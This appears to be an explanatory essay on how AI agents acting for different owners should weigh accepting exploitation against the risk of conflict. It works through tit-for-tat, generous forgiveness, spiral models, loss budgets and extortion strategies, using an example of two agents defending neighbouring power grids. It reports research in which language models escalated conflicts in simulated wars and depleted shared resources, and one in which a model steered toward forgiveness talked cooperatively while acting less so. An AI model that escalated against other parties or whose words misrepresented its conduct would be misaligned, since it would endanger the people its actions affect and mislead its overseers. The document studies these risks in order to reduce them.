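# Accepting exploitation to lower the risk of conflict between powerful AI agents

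## The choice between being exploited and risking conflict

AI agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision. When agents that work for different owners meet, each needs a policy for responding when another appears to wrong it. An agent that always retaliates is hard to exploit, but it can start or prolong a conflict. An agent that lets wrongs pass avoids conflict more often, but it loses out whenever the other agent really was exploiting it. The problem is much older than computers and spans several fields. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on avoiding conflict between very powerful AI systems, draws on international relations, game theory and behavioural economics, among others.

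Suppose two AI agents defend neighbouring power grids that share a transmission line but have different owners, in different countries. One night the eastern agent finds commands arriving at a substation controller from a server that the western agent runs. Nobody in the east authorised them. They could be the first stage of an attack, or a routine maintenance scan configured with the wrong address. The eastern agent could, for example, disable the western server and cut the flow of power across the shared line. Or it could hold back by blocking the commands, changing its passwords and asking the western side what happened.

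If the commands are an attack and the eastern agent responds, it may stop the attack before any breakers open, and the western owner learns that attacks have consequences, though the western agent may also retaliate harder. If they are an attack and the eastern agent holds back, the attacker keeps whatever it has already learned about the eastern grid and can try again, or demand something in return for stopping. If the commands are an accident, holding back takes up a few hours of engineers' time, while responding means attacking a neighbour that did nothing hostile. The western agent then sees a dead server and a lost line, has good reason to think the attack was unprovoked, and may answer in kind. This is how a retaliation spiral begins, in which each side's response draws another, whether or not anyone meant the first act as an attack.

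The two errors are rarely equally harmful. Suppose that holding back during a real attack leaves the eastern owner 10 units worse off than responding would have, and that responding to an accident leaves the owner 40 units worse off than holding back. Responding is then better only if the chance of a real attack is above 40/(40 + 10), or 80%. If the two losses were swapped, the threshold would fall to 20%. But this calculation assumes that the western agent doesn't adapt to the eastern agent's threshold. A western agent that knew about the 80% threshold could disguise its intrusions so that each one looked only 70% likely to be deliberate, and the eastern agent would put up with all of them.

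### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theorists study a simple version of this kind of problem called the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. For the grid agents, cooperating could mean staying out of each other's systems, and defecting could mean breaking in for some advantage. Each cell in the table gives the eastern agent's payoff first.

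| | West cooperates | West defects |
|---|---|---|
| **East cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **East defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four numbers have standard names. T, the temptation, is the 5 that a lone defector gets. R, the reward, is the 3 that each player gets if both cooperate. P, the punishment, is the 1 that each gets if both defect, and S, the "sucker" payoff, is the 0 that a lone cooperator gets. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains, the order T > R > P > S is enough to produce the dilemma. If West cooperates, East does better by defecting (5 against 3). If West defects, East still does better by defecting (1 against 0). West can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. With these numbers, R is also larger than the average of T and S (3 against 2.5), so the players cannot do better than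 steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

In a repeated game, a player can use its current move to reward or punish the other's earlier moves. The simplest policy, unconditional cooperation, ignores this possibility and cooperates in every round. Over ten rounds against an opponent that always defects, it scores 0 to the opponent's 50. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It is the best-known example of conditional cooperation, which means cooperating as long as the other side does and responding when it does not. Two tit-for-tat players score 30 each over ten rounds. Against an opponent that always defects, tit-for-tat loses the first round and then defects as well, scoring 9 to the opponent's 14. One well-known weakness is that a single misread move can lead two tit-for-tat players to take turns punishing each other.

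The standard game matches the power grid case only loosely, because its players learn for certain what the other one did, while the eastern agent's difficulty is that it does not know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant with a third move, opting out, which pays something between P and R. Defection then no longer dominates, since a player that expects the other to defect does better to opt out. Two trading agents can often do this, but agents at either end of a shared power line mostly cannot.

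### Being exploited, being in conflict, and forgiving

Exploitation here means gaining from another agent's cooperation or concessions while leaving it worse off than a fair arrangement would. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents deal with other organisations' agents, describes two forms. In "last-mile betrayal", an agent builds trust over many dealings, then defects when the most is at stake. In policy exploitation, an agent finds a flaw in its counterpart and builds a strategy around it. This is easiest when the exploiting agent is more capable or better informed.

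Exploitability is how much an opponent who knows an agent's policy can make it lose. For two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines it exactly, as the most an opponent can earn against a given strategy minus what the opponent would earn in equilibrium, when neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. Skill in ordinary play does not guarantee low exploitability. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues trained a program to search for an opponent's weaknesses, and it learned to exploit even an AlphaZero-type agent, a kind of system known for superhuman play at chess and Go.

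Outside zero-sum games, the measure needs more careful interpretation, because an opponent can hurt an agent without gaining anything. In the ten-round example, mutual cooperation would have given each player 30 points. Tit-for-tat's 9 points against the constant defector are 21 short of that, but the defector's 14 are also 16 short. After the first round, the two are in a conflict that leaves both worse off. An opponent that knew tit-for-tat's rule and wanted only the highest score would cooperate nine times and defect in the last round, finishing with 32 points to tit-for-tat's 27. Against an opponent that responds this way to the agent's rule, tit-for-tat gives up 3 points compared with mutual cooperation, while unconditional cooperation gives up all 30 because the opponent would defect every round.

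Conflict is mutual harm that leaves both sides worse off than some agreement they could have made. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines it more broadly, as any Pareto-inefficient outcome among agents whose goals partly overlap. An outcome is Pareto-inefficient if some change could make one agent better off without making another worse off. This definition includes war, lawsuits and the depletion of a shared fishery.

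On either definition, exploitation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not conflict, because when East cooperates and West defects, no other outcome would help East without hurting West. The payoffs add up to 5, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. Someone who cared only about the total would much rather East accept exploitation than have both sides fight. East's owner has reason to disagree, because exploitation gives East 0, the worst payoff in the table. Most of the disagreement about what agents should do starts from this difference between what is best for the total and what is best for East's owner.

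An agent retaliates when it harms another agent, or stops cooperating with it, because of something that agent did. Restraint means not retaliating, or retaliating less than the harm received, when retaliation is possible. An agent that cannot retaliate may look peaceful, but it is weak rather than restrained. Forgiveness is narrower than restraint and means returning to cooperation after an apparent wrong without first retaliating in equal measure.

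Forgiveness is easy to confuse with conceding a contested resource or leaving oneself undefended. If the western agent sends the eastern one a string of false and insulting accusations, and the eastern agent keeps sharing its weather forecasts, it has forgiven the western agent and loses almost nothing by doing so. If both grids want the capacity of the shared line during a heatwave, and the eastern agent settles for a third when an even split would be fair, it has conceded a contested resource. Its customers may feel the difference, though there may have been no wrong to forgive. If the eastern agent leaves its controllers on the factory password, it has left itself undefended, which seldom does anything for peace. Blocking an intruder's commands is not retaliation, because it takes nothing from the neighbour that the neighbour had a right to, so an agent can forgive every insult and still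 secure its controllers.

These definitions depend more on what an agent does than on how it sounds. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), researchers steered a language model toward forgiveness by adjusting its internal activations while it played simple economic games, including one where a player decides how much money to trust to a partner. Under strong steering, the model talked about "rebuilding confidence", and a second model, acting as judge, rated this kind of language as highly forgiving. But the steered model's choices became less forgiving, as it sent small, cautious sums of around $30.

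*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a less clear-cut case. A language-model agent played a repeated game for profit in which lower moves are more cooperative. In round six, the experimenters made its opponent play an aggressive 5.625, and the agent retaliated with 5.0. They then had the opponent drop to 2.5 as an apology, and the agent came back down to 3.75. The paper calls this forgiveness, but conditional cooperation may be a better name, because the opponent gave up profit by dropping so low and the agent had arguably already been partly compensated.

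### Why the question arises for AI agents

People, companies and states have always faced this choice. AI agents change it partly because each acts for a principal (a person, firm or state), who bears the loss if the agent gives way. The principal's intentions also don't reliably predict what the agent will do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a gap between specification and execution, in which an owner commits to fair dealing but whether the commitment holds depends on how the agent interprets its instructions in the middle of a negotiation. So the eastern agent would learn less from a sincere promise by the western owner than it might hope. Hammond and colleagues point out that even agents that serve their principals faithfully can end up in conflict if the principals want incompatible things.

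Hammond and colleagues argue that competition pushes owners toward agents that act faster than their overseers can, which leaves people little time to step in when the agents start reacting to one another. They draw this lesson from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Hammond and colleagues expect delegation to AI agents to increase the speed and scale of conflict in some circumstances. They also acknowledge that a robust AI system could avoid some of the errors of judgement that make human conflicts worse, because it can weigh more information and more possible outcomes before it acts.

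The agents' reach is also growing. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues already cited agents that traded million-dollar assets and systems that recommended actions to military commanders, and they expected energy management and other critical infrastructure to follow. The experiments they report give reason to worry about how such agents would behave. Rivera and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight simulated nations. All five models they tested escalated in some form, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available. Piatti and colleagues (2024) had models manage shared resources such as a fishing lake, and even the best models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. These experiments put 2024 models in scripted scenarios, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current agent would start a conflict, but they do show that a model can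 drift into one without being attacked first.

The last difference is that developers choose, at least in part, how an AI agent will react before it meets its first opponent. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes rules about whose instructions its models should follow, and an expectation that models control their side effects on the world when they fill in details on their own. Developers can write a similar rule about retaliation, but they may also overlook it. Hammond and colleagues suggest adjusting training data and methods to make agents less vengeful, but they add that cooperation in many settings depends on a willingness to punish defectors. They consider vengefulness a crude way to do this and would prefer punishment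 calibrated to avoid needless damage. As the steering experiment showed, developers do not always get the disposition they aim for. Because they can copy a model as often as they like, thousands of agents may share the same weakness in their policy.

Writers on these problems take four views. Some favor restraint, and some want agents to stay firm. Others would let an agent concede only in ways that make the exploiter lose something, and others would focus on making conflict less destructive when it happens. Few of them defend a complete answer for AI agents, so each view draws on several works, often about narrower problems. The views differ on how often an apparent attack is really a mistake, whether restraint invites more exploitation, how much high stakes and irreversible losses should change an agent's policy, and who bears the loss when it gives in.

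## The case for restraint

The case for restraint is that strict reciprocity often does more harm than the exploitation it prevents, at least between agents that will deal with each other many times. The arguments come from game theory, Cold War writing on arms races, and a little recent work on AI.

Agents make mistakes, both in what they do and in how they interpret each other's actions. Game theorists call both kinds of error "noise", and even a small amount makes tit-for-tat perform much worse.

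### What noise does to tit-for-tat

Suppose two tit-for-tat players face the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), and each player's move comes out as the opposite of what it intended 1% of the time. They begin by cooperating and earn 3 each per round. After about 50 rounds one of them, say East, defects by mistake. In the next round West copies East's defection, while East copies West's cooperation. They keep swapping roles in this way, so each earns 5 and 0 in turn, an average of 2.5 per round.

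Only another error can break this pattern. If the player about to defect cooperates by mistake, both go back to cooperating. If the player about to cooperate defects by mistake, both then defect and earn 1 per round until another error starts them alternating again. These two errors are equally likely, so in the long run the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in mutual cooperation, half alternating, and a quarter in mutual defection. All four outcomes are then equally common, and the average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

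This result does not depend on the error rate. If errors were a hundred times rarer, each phase would last a hundred times longer, but the proportions would stay the same. Molander (1985) showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that tit-for-tat's performance "deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels". Sigmund reaches the same conclusion in the chapter "Direct Reciprocity" of *The Calculus of Selfishness* for the donation game, a simple Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player can give the other a benefit b at a cost c to itself. Two tit-for-tat players in that game get half the payoff of steady cooperation.

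Sigmund also considers errors that go only one way. A player that means to help may fail to, for example because it has run out of funds, but a player that means to refuse seldom helps by accident. If only the first kind of error occurs, no error can restore cooperation, and two tit-for-tat players end up defecting against each other permanently. This seems closer to the grid agents' situation, because a badly configured scan can look like an attack, but it is hard to see how an attack could turn into cooperation by mistake.

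How much this matters depends on how long the agents deal with each other. Over ten rounds with 1% errors, two tit-for-tat players have about an 82% chance of making no mistakes, so strict reciprocity does them very little harm. Over ten thousand rounds, they will almost certainly spend most of their time in some kind of feud. Software agents that trade or share infrastructure could play that many rounds in a day.

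### How much forgiveness is safe

Molander argued that some unconditional generosity repairs the damage, and that a player can be this generous without exposing itself to exploitation. The resulting strategy, called generous tit-for-tat, always cooperates after the other player cooperates. After a defection, it cooperates with some probability g and otherwise defects. The difficulty is finding how large g can be before the other player gains by defecting.

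An opponent could try to exploit this policy by defecting once and then cooperating again. The defection gains it T − R, which is 2 points here. In the next round the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − g, and this costs the opponent R − S, or 3 points. The defection doesn't pay as long as 3(1 − g) is at least 2, so g can be at most 1/3. An opponent could also defect in every round. It would then earn 5 whenever the generous player forgave it and 1 otherwise, and this comes to less than 3 per round as long as g is below 1/2. The safe level of forgiveness is the smaller of the two limits:

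g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}

With these payoffs, g is 1/3. EGTtools, a software library for evolutionary game theory, uses the same formula in its version of the strategy. At exactly 1/3, an opponent neither gains nor loses by defecting once, so an agent should forgive slightly less often to give its opponent a positive reason to cooperate. The formula also assumes that errors are rare, that the opponent tries only to maximize its own score, and that both players give later rounds as much weight as the current one. In the donation game, both limits equal 1 − c/b, the value Sigmund derives.

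Forgiving a third of the time is enough to keep feuds short. Each player answers a defection with probability 2/3, so a feud that starts by mistake has an expected 1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + ... = 3 defections, including the mistake. With 1% errors, two generous players earn about 2.97 each per round, compared with 2.25 for two strict ones. A constant defector earns (1/3 × 5) + (2/3 × 1) = 2.33 per round against the generous player, less than the 3 it could have earned by cooperating.

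But the generous player suffers in that last match too, earning only 0.67 per round when tit-for-tat would have earned about 1. Whether generosity is worth it depends on whom the agent meets. Suppose an agent can't tell its opponents apart in advance, and each is either a strict tit-for-tat player or a constant defector. Against tit-for-tat players, switching from strict to generous reciprocity raises the agent's average from 2.25 to about 2.92, because one forgiving player is enough to end a feud. Against constant defectors, the switch lowers its average by about 0.33. With these numbers, generosity raises the agent's overall average unless more than two-thirds of its opponents are constant defectors. That threshold is surprisingly high, but it holds only for long interactions and would fall if cooperation were worth less.

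A 1992 computer experiment by Nowak and Sigmund produced a similar result without hand-picked opponents. As *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (2015) recounts, they added a strategy very close to tit-for-tat to a population of 99 random strategies and let successful strategies spread. At first the strategy closest to constant defection drove out nearly everything else. Then near-tit-for-tat took over. After a much longer time, it lost out to a generous strategy, the one in the sample closest to always rewarding cooperation and forgiving a third of defections.

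The order of events in that experiment complicates the case for restraint. Sigmund points out that generous tit-for-tat can never beat constant defectors on its own and needs tit-for-tat to clear them away first. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) finds similar limits in a version of the game in which players take turns. Its successful strategy, Forgiver, answers a defection with one defection and then offers to cooperate again. It does better than tit-for-tat because it corrects errors, but it fails in a population that exploiters already dominate, and opponents can exploit it when cooperation is worth too little. The formula for g shows how much the value of cooperation matters, since lowering the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 2.6 would cut the safe rate of forgiveness from 33% to about 8%.

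### Other ways to recover from an error

Random forgiveness is crude because the agent forgives deliberate attacks as often as accidents. Contrite tit-for-tat is meant to improve on this by tracking who is at fault. A player that defects without provocation loses its good standing, accepts one round of punishment without hitting back, and regains its standing by cooperating. Another strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. If one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperating.

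The table compares these policies using the same payoffs. The first column assumes a 1% chance of error in carrying out each move, and the other two assume no errors. All figures are long-run averages per round.

| Policy | Earns against a copy of itself | Earns against a constant defector | Constant defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperation | 2.99 | 0 | 5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1 | 1 |
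| Generous tit-for-tat | 2.97 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.95 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.98 | 1 | 1 |

Contrite tit-for-tat recovers from mistakes and gives a defector nothing extra, but it relies on both players agreeing about what happened. If West wrongly believes that East defected, West retaliates. East sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates too. Each thinks itself justified, so the two return to the alternating feud. For the grid agents, contrition would work if the western agent discovered that its own scan had gone to the wrong address, and could then let the eastern response pass. It wouldn't help if the eastern agent had misread an ordinary log file, because the western agent would have done nothing wrong.

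Players can recover from errors even under quite harsh policies if the punishment ends. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) studies games in which players can revise their planned moves at random moments before a deadline, and make a mistake at 2% of these opportunities. The usual strategy is the grim trigger, in which a single deviation, even an accidental one, leads to retaliation until the deadline. Limited retaliation lets players return to cooperation, and in the paper's simulations it helped them obtain high payoffs despite the mistakes.

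### When each response is larger than the last

So far every defection has done the same amount of damage. In real conflicts, a response can be larger than the act it answers. A simple model, which is an illustration and doesn't come from the literature, shows how much difference this makes. One agent does harm of size h to another. The victim retaliates with probability r, and its retaliation does k times as much harm as it suffered. The first agent then answers in the same way, and so on. Each step multiplies the expected harm by rk, so the expected total is

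h + rkh + (rk)²h + ... = h/(1 − rk)

as long as rk is less than 1. Once rk reaches 1, the sum has no limit.

If k is 1 and r is 2/3, the total is 3h, the same as for the three defections under generous tit-for-tat. If each response instead overshoots by 40%, k is 1.4. The expected total is then about 3.3h if the agents retaliate half the time, 15h if they retaliate two-thirds of the time, and unlimited if they retaliate more than about 71% of the time. So a rate of forgiveness that works well when responses are proportionate can fail badly when they are too large.

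Some experimental evidence supports a value of k around 1.4, at least in people. In *Two Eyes for an Eye*, Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003) had pairs of volunteers take turns pressing on each other's fingers, and told each volunteer to use the same force they had just felt. The force still rose by an average of 38% at each turn. In a further test, the researchers found that people feel a force they produce as weaker than an equal force from outside, so each volunteer could escalate while honestly trying to match the other.

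AI agents don't have the nervous system behind this effect, so the 38% is not an estimate for them. They may overshoot for other reasons. An agent usually has a complete record of the damage to its own systems but only a rough estimate of the damage it did elsewhere. It may also respond more forcefully to deter the next attack. But developers can measure an agent's responses in simulation and correct a tendency to overshoot, which is much harder to do with people.

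The model also gives a reason to hold back even if the other side won't. Suppose the western agent responds to every harm with one 1.4 times as large. The eastern agent can still keep the expected total harm finite by retaliating less than about 51% of the time, because every two steps of the chain multiply the expected harm by 1.4 × 1.4 × r, where r is the eastern agent's probability of retaliating. If it retaliates a quarter of the time, the expected total is about 2.6h.

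The model leaves out deterrence. It takes the first harm as given, although an agent known to retaliate may suffer fewer attacks. With k at 1.4, raising r from 1/2 to 2/3 makes the total harm from each incident 4.5 times as large, so the firmer policy would have to prevent more than 78% of incidents to make up for it. This might be possible if most incidents are deliberate, but it is hard to see how any threat could prevent so many if most are accidents.

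### The spiral model

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis described a "spiral model" in which two states escalate in this way although neither wants a conflict. One state buys weapons only to defend itself. Its neighbour can't be sure what the weapons are for and arms in response. The first state knows it has no plans to attack, assumes the neighbour knows this too, and concludes that the neighbour must be arming for aggression. Both sides now have more weapons and more evidence of each other's hostility, and neither is safer.

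Noise in the repeated game is a random slip, and the players know that slips happen. In Jervis's account, the misreading is systematic, because each side interprets the other's defensive acts as threats and overlooks how threatening its own acts look. The eastern agent might respond to the strange commands by mapping the western network in case it needs to act later. To the western side, this would look like preparation for an attack. More firmness then produces more of the behaviour it was meant to stop.

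Jervis contrasted the spiral model with a deterrence model, in which the other side really is aggressive and takes concessions as a sign of weakness. He argued that the right policy depends on what the other side intends. The spiral model therefore supports restraint only for agents whose counterparts are mostly defensive. But it does weaken one common argument for firmness. A hostile reaction to a firm response is poor evidence that the counterpart was hostile all along, since a frightened counterpart would react the same way.

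### Osgood's graduated concessions

If two sides are already in a spiral of escalation, one of them has to stop first and risk looking weak. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to do this during the Cold War, in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out on schedule, and invites the other to respond with a step of its own. It doesn't demand anything in return for the first few steps. If the other side reciprocates, the steps get larger. If the other side attacks, the first side resists only that attack. Throughout, it keeps the ability to defend itself and to retaliate, so that no single concession can be fatal.

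For example, the eastern agent might announce that it will stop scanning the western network for a week, and give the western agent a way to verify the pause. It would keep its own controllers locked and retain its ability to cut the shared line. If the western agent responded by publishing its maintenance schedule, the eastern agent could extend the pause to a month. If the western agent used the week to break in, the eastern agent would lose a week of information about its neighbour, a loss it should be able to tolerate.

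Osgood's proposal fixes a weakness of generous tit-for-tat. When a generous player forgives at random, its opponent may not notice, or may mistake the forgiveness for an error or an inability to respond. An announced step that others can verify is harder to misread. Taking such a step should also be easier in one respect for an AI agent than for a government, since the agent's owner could publish its policy and let outsiders test it. Supporters often cite 1963, when President Kennedy announced a halt to American nuclear tests in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained, and the two superpowers signed a test ban treaty less than two months later. But this single case can't show that the announcement caused the treaty, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments not long before.

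### Restraint in proposals for AI agents

Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, comes closest to stating the position for AI. He says that an agent facing a hostile counterpart should be able to resist exploitation while avoiding an escalating conflict. Its punishments should be proportionate and, unlike a grim trigger, should never permanently rule out cooperation. He also argues that agents may seem to wrong each other even when both see every payoff and make no errors, because they may have different ideas of fairness. One may favour the deal that maximises the product of both sides' gains, while the other favours the deal that gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Each may then regard the other's honest offer as exploitation.

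Baumann suggests that agents should cooperate by degrees. In his scheme, an agent maximises its own payoff plus α times the other agent's payoff, where α runs from 0 (pure self-interest) to 1 (full cooperation). The agent estimates how much weight the other agent gives its interests, either from that agent's actions or from the rewards it has been receiving, and sets its own α to match. He adds that it may make sense to set α slightly higher, to give the other agent the benefit of the doubt.

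Suppose the extra amount is 0.1. Against a completely selfish agent, α stays at 0.1, so an agent following the rule would give up at most 1 point for the other to gain 10. Two agents that both follow the rule and start at 0.3 would move to 0.4, then 0.5, and eventually reach full cooperation. But if each underestimates the other by 0.15, their α falls by 0.05 at every step and they end up selfish. The extra amount has to be larger than the bias in the agents' judgement, just as retaliation has to be rarer when each response overshoots. Baumann did not test the rule and acknowledges that estimating another agent's cooperativeness is very difficult.

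### A limit on how much an agent can lose

Generous tit-for-tat has no limit on its total losses. Against a constant defector, it loses about a third of a point per round compared with tit-for-tat, so it is about 33 points behind after 100 rounds and 333 after 1,000. An obvious improvement is to set a limit on losses to exploitation in advance and stop forgiving when the agent reaches it. With a limit of 5 points, the agent would keep forgiving the constant defector for about 15 rounds.

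In *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021) worked out what such a budget can achieve. They define an agent's safe value as the highest average payoff it can guarantee itself whatever its opponent does. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 0.75, mutual defection pays 0.25, and a lone cooperator gets 0. The safe value is 0.25, which an agent can guarantee by always defecting. A perfectly safe agent would therefore never cooperate first, so two of them would never cooperate at all. The paper concludes that some trade-off between safety and cooperation is unavoidable.

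They then show that the trade-off is much milder than it looks. An agent begins with a small amount of "risk capital", the amount it is willing to lose, which lets it cooperate with a low probability. If the opponent responds well, the agent earns more than its safe value and adds the surplus to its risk capital, so it can cooperate more often in later rounds. If the opponent defects, the capital shrinks and the agent falls back toward safe play.

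An agent that starts by risking little can soon risk much more, because the returns from cooperation compound. When the gain from a round of returned cooperation equals the loss from a round of exploitation, the agent can raise its probability of cooperating by a factor of about 1.6 per round. An agent that can risk cooperating only 1% of the time at the start could then cooperate with certainty after about 10 rounds, and one that starts at 0.1% would need about 15. This delay doesn't get longer when the game does, so in a long interaction the agent loses very little from it. The result depends on meeting an opponent that rewards cooperation.

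Roman and colleagues also trained agents to follow this policy for 100 rounds, where steady cooperation would score 75 points and steady defection 25. With no initial risk capital, an agent scored 34.12 against a copy of itself and 24.82 against an opponent that defected. Raising the initial capital to its maximum of 1 increased the score against a copy by more than 11 points, to 45.35, and reduced the score against the defector by 0.18, to 24.64. An agent trained only to encourage cooperation scored 55.21 against its own copy but 9.89 against the defector.

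These were small neural networks in very simple games, and even the better version scored well below the 75 points available. Still, this is probably the strongest result in favour of restraint, because even an owner who doesn't care about the other side would have reason to accept the policy. An owner can also understand a budget more easily than a probability of forgiveness. For example, the eastern grid's operators could decide how much outage or lost revenue they would accept each year from giving a neighbour the benefit of the doubt.

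Roman and colleagues point out a serious gap in this protection. Their policy defends against an opponent that tries to push the agent below its safe value, but not against one that leaves it slightly above. In the 100-round game, an opponent that let the agent earn 26 points would never use up the budget, although an even split would give the agent 75. The policy also requires the agent to know its safe value and to recognise cooperation, which is easy in a game with two moves but hard in a system as complex as a power grid.

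### The assumption that play continues

All of these arguments depend on an agent surviving its losses to play again. Generous tit-for-tat makes up in later rounds what it loses by forgiving, risk capital needs time to grow, and Osgood's first step makes sense only if the side that takes it survives a betrayal.

Even ordinary uncertainty about the future lowers the rate at which an agent can safely forgive. Suppose another round follows each one with probability w. A defector then faces retaliation only if there is a next round, and with the payoffs used above, the safe rate of forgiveness becomes 1 − 2/(3w). This is 33% when play is certain to continue, 26% when w is 0.9, and 17% when w is 0.8. When w is two-thirds, the rate is zero, and an agent that forgives at all gives its opponent a reason to defect. These figures assume that a loss does not affect whether there is another round, which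 would be false if the strange commands on the substation controller could destroy the equipment the eastern agent needs to respond.

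## The case for firmness

Most calculations that favour restraint assume that an agent will be wronged at a fixed rate. People who favour firmness think the rate depends on the agent's policy, because other agents watch how it responds and adjust what they try. If so, an agent that accepts exploitation to keep the peace will face more exploitation than it planned for, and perhaps more conflict.

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes two agents that can read each other's source code and play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each agent gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each agent would get 12 points in total if both always cooperated and 8 if both always defected. One agent proposes to defect in only one round while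 the other cooperates in all four, which would give the proposer 14 points and the other agent 9.

Accepting this one offer gets an agent 9 instead of 8, but if its code shows that it would accept, nobody who reads the code has a reason to offer it 12. Yudkowsky considers it obvious that a rational agent should refuse, but that depends on what the other agents do when they expect a refusal. If a share f of them would then offer the fair deal and the rest would defect throughout, refusing earns 12f + 8(1 − f) on average. This is more than 9 whenever f is above one quarter, so refusing can be the better policy even if most exploiters would defect rather than offer the fair deal.

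The general argument has three premises:

1. Other agents can learn or predict how an agent responds to pressure.
2. If the agent tends to yield, pressing it pays better, so others press it more often and ask for more.
3. More pressure means larger losses and, in the end, more conflict.

### Learning an agent's policy

In repeated play, each player receives enough data to estimate the other's strategy statistically, as Akin (2012) notes in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. If an agent forgives about half of all defections, an opponent that defects 20 times can estimate that rate to within about 22 percentage points, with 95% confidence, and one that defects 100 times can estimate it to within about 10 points. AI agents should be easier to study than people or governments, because an opponent that obtains a copy of the same model can run these tests in private, where its defections carry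 no penalty and damage no one's trust.

This is less of a worry when agents meet only once, or when each owner gives its agent private instructions that a test copy lacks. An owner might then hope to keep a soft policy secret, but it would want a firm policy known, because a policy can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it.

### When yielding makes pressure pay

Not every concession encourages exploitation. With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), a generous tit-for-tat player that forgives less than a third of defections gives a self-interested opponent no reason to defect. This is the best reply to the second premise, and it shows that a player can be firm without retaliating against every defection.

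The threshold depends on the opponent's payoffs, which the agent usually has to guess. If the opponent secretly gets 5.5 from defecting while the agent cooperates, the safe rate of forgiveness falls from 33% to 17%. If the agent still forgives a third of the time, the opponent gains an average of half a point from each defection. Opponents also have a reason to understate their gains. An agent that can't estimate these gains should forgive less often than the formula suggests.

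The threshold also depends on the agent's own policy staying fixed. An agent that keeps adjusting its play to raise its score has a different weakness.

### Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can force a fixed relationship between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. They call the strategies that do this "zero-determinant" strategies, after a step in the proof. Each consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. In the extortionate kind, the probabilities guarantee that

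extorter's score − P = χ × (other player's score − P)

where P is the payoff for mutual defection and χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. A player's surplus is the amount by which its score exceeds P, so the extorter's surplus is always χ times the other player's.

In their worked example, χ is 3. The extorter cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after the other player alone defected, and 7/26 after the extorter alone defected. It never cooperates after mutual defection. If the other player starts by always defecting, the two soon reach mutual defection, where each earns 1 per round. The other player then tries cooperating occasionally after mutual defection, and its score rises. It keeps making small changes that raise its score until it cooperates in every round.

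The extorter now cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in 4. The cooperator averages 3 × 7/11, or 1.91 points. The extorter averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11, or 3.73, which is more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. The surpluses are 0.91 and 2.73, a ratio of one to three. The cooperator can't improve its score by retaliating, because anything that lowers the extorter's surplus lowers its own too.

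Press and Dyson simulated ten players that adapted in different ways to an extorter with χ set to 5. All ten ended up cooperating, earning 1.59 to the extorter's 3.94, but Press and Dyson did not prove that an adapting player always will. A longer memory gives the victim no advantage. The extorter is limited because a very large χ would leave the victim with almost no reason to cooperate.

The next table gives long-run averages per round for several policies against the extorter with χ = 3, calculated from its four probabilities and assuming no errors.

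| Policy facing the extorter | Policy earns | Extorter earns |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperation | 1.91 | 3.73 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (forgives 1/3) | 1.54 | 2.62 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| Constant defection | 1 | 1 |
| The same extortionate strategy | 1 | 1 |

Against both kinds of tit-for-tat, the extorter would have done better by cooperating and earning 3. Extortion works only against an agent that will adapt to it, so the dangerous trait here is the habit of choosing the best response to whatever the other side does, rather than forgiveness. Developers who train agents to maximise their own rewards may produce this habit unintentionally.

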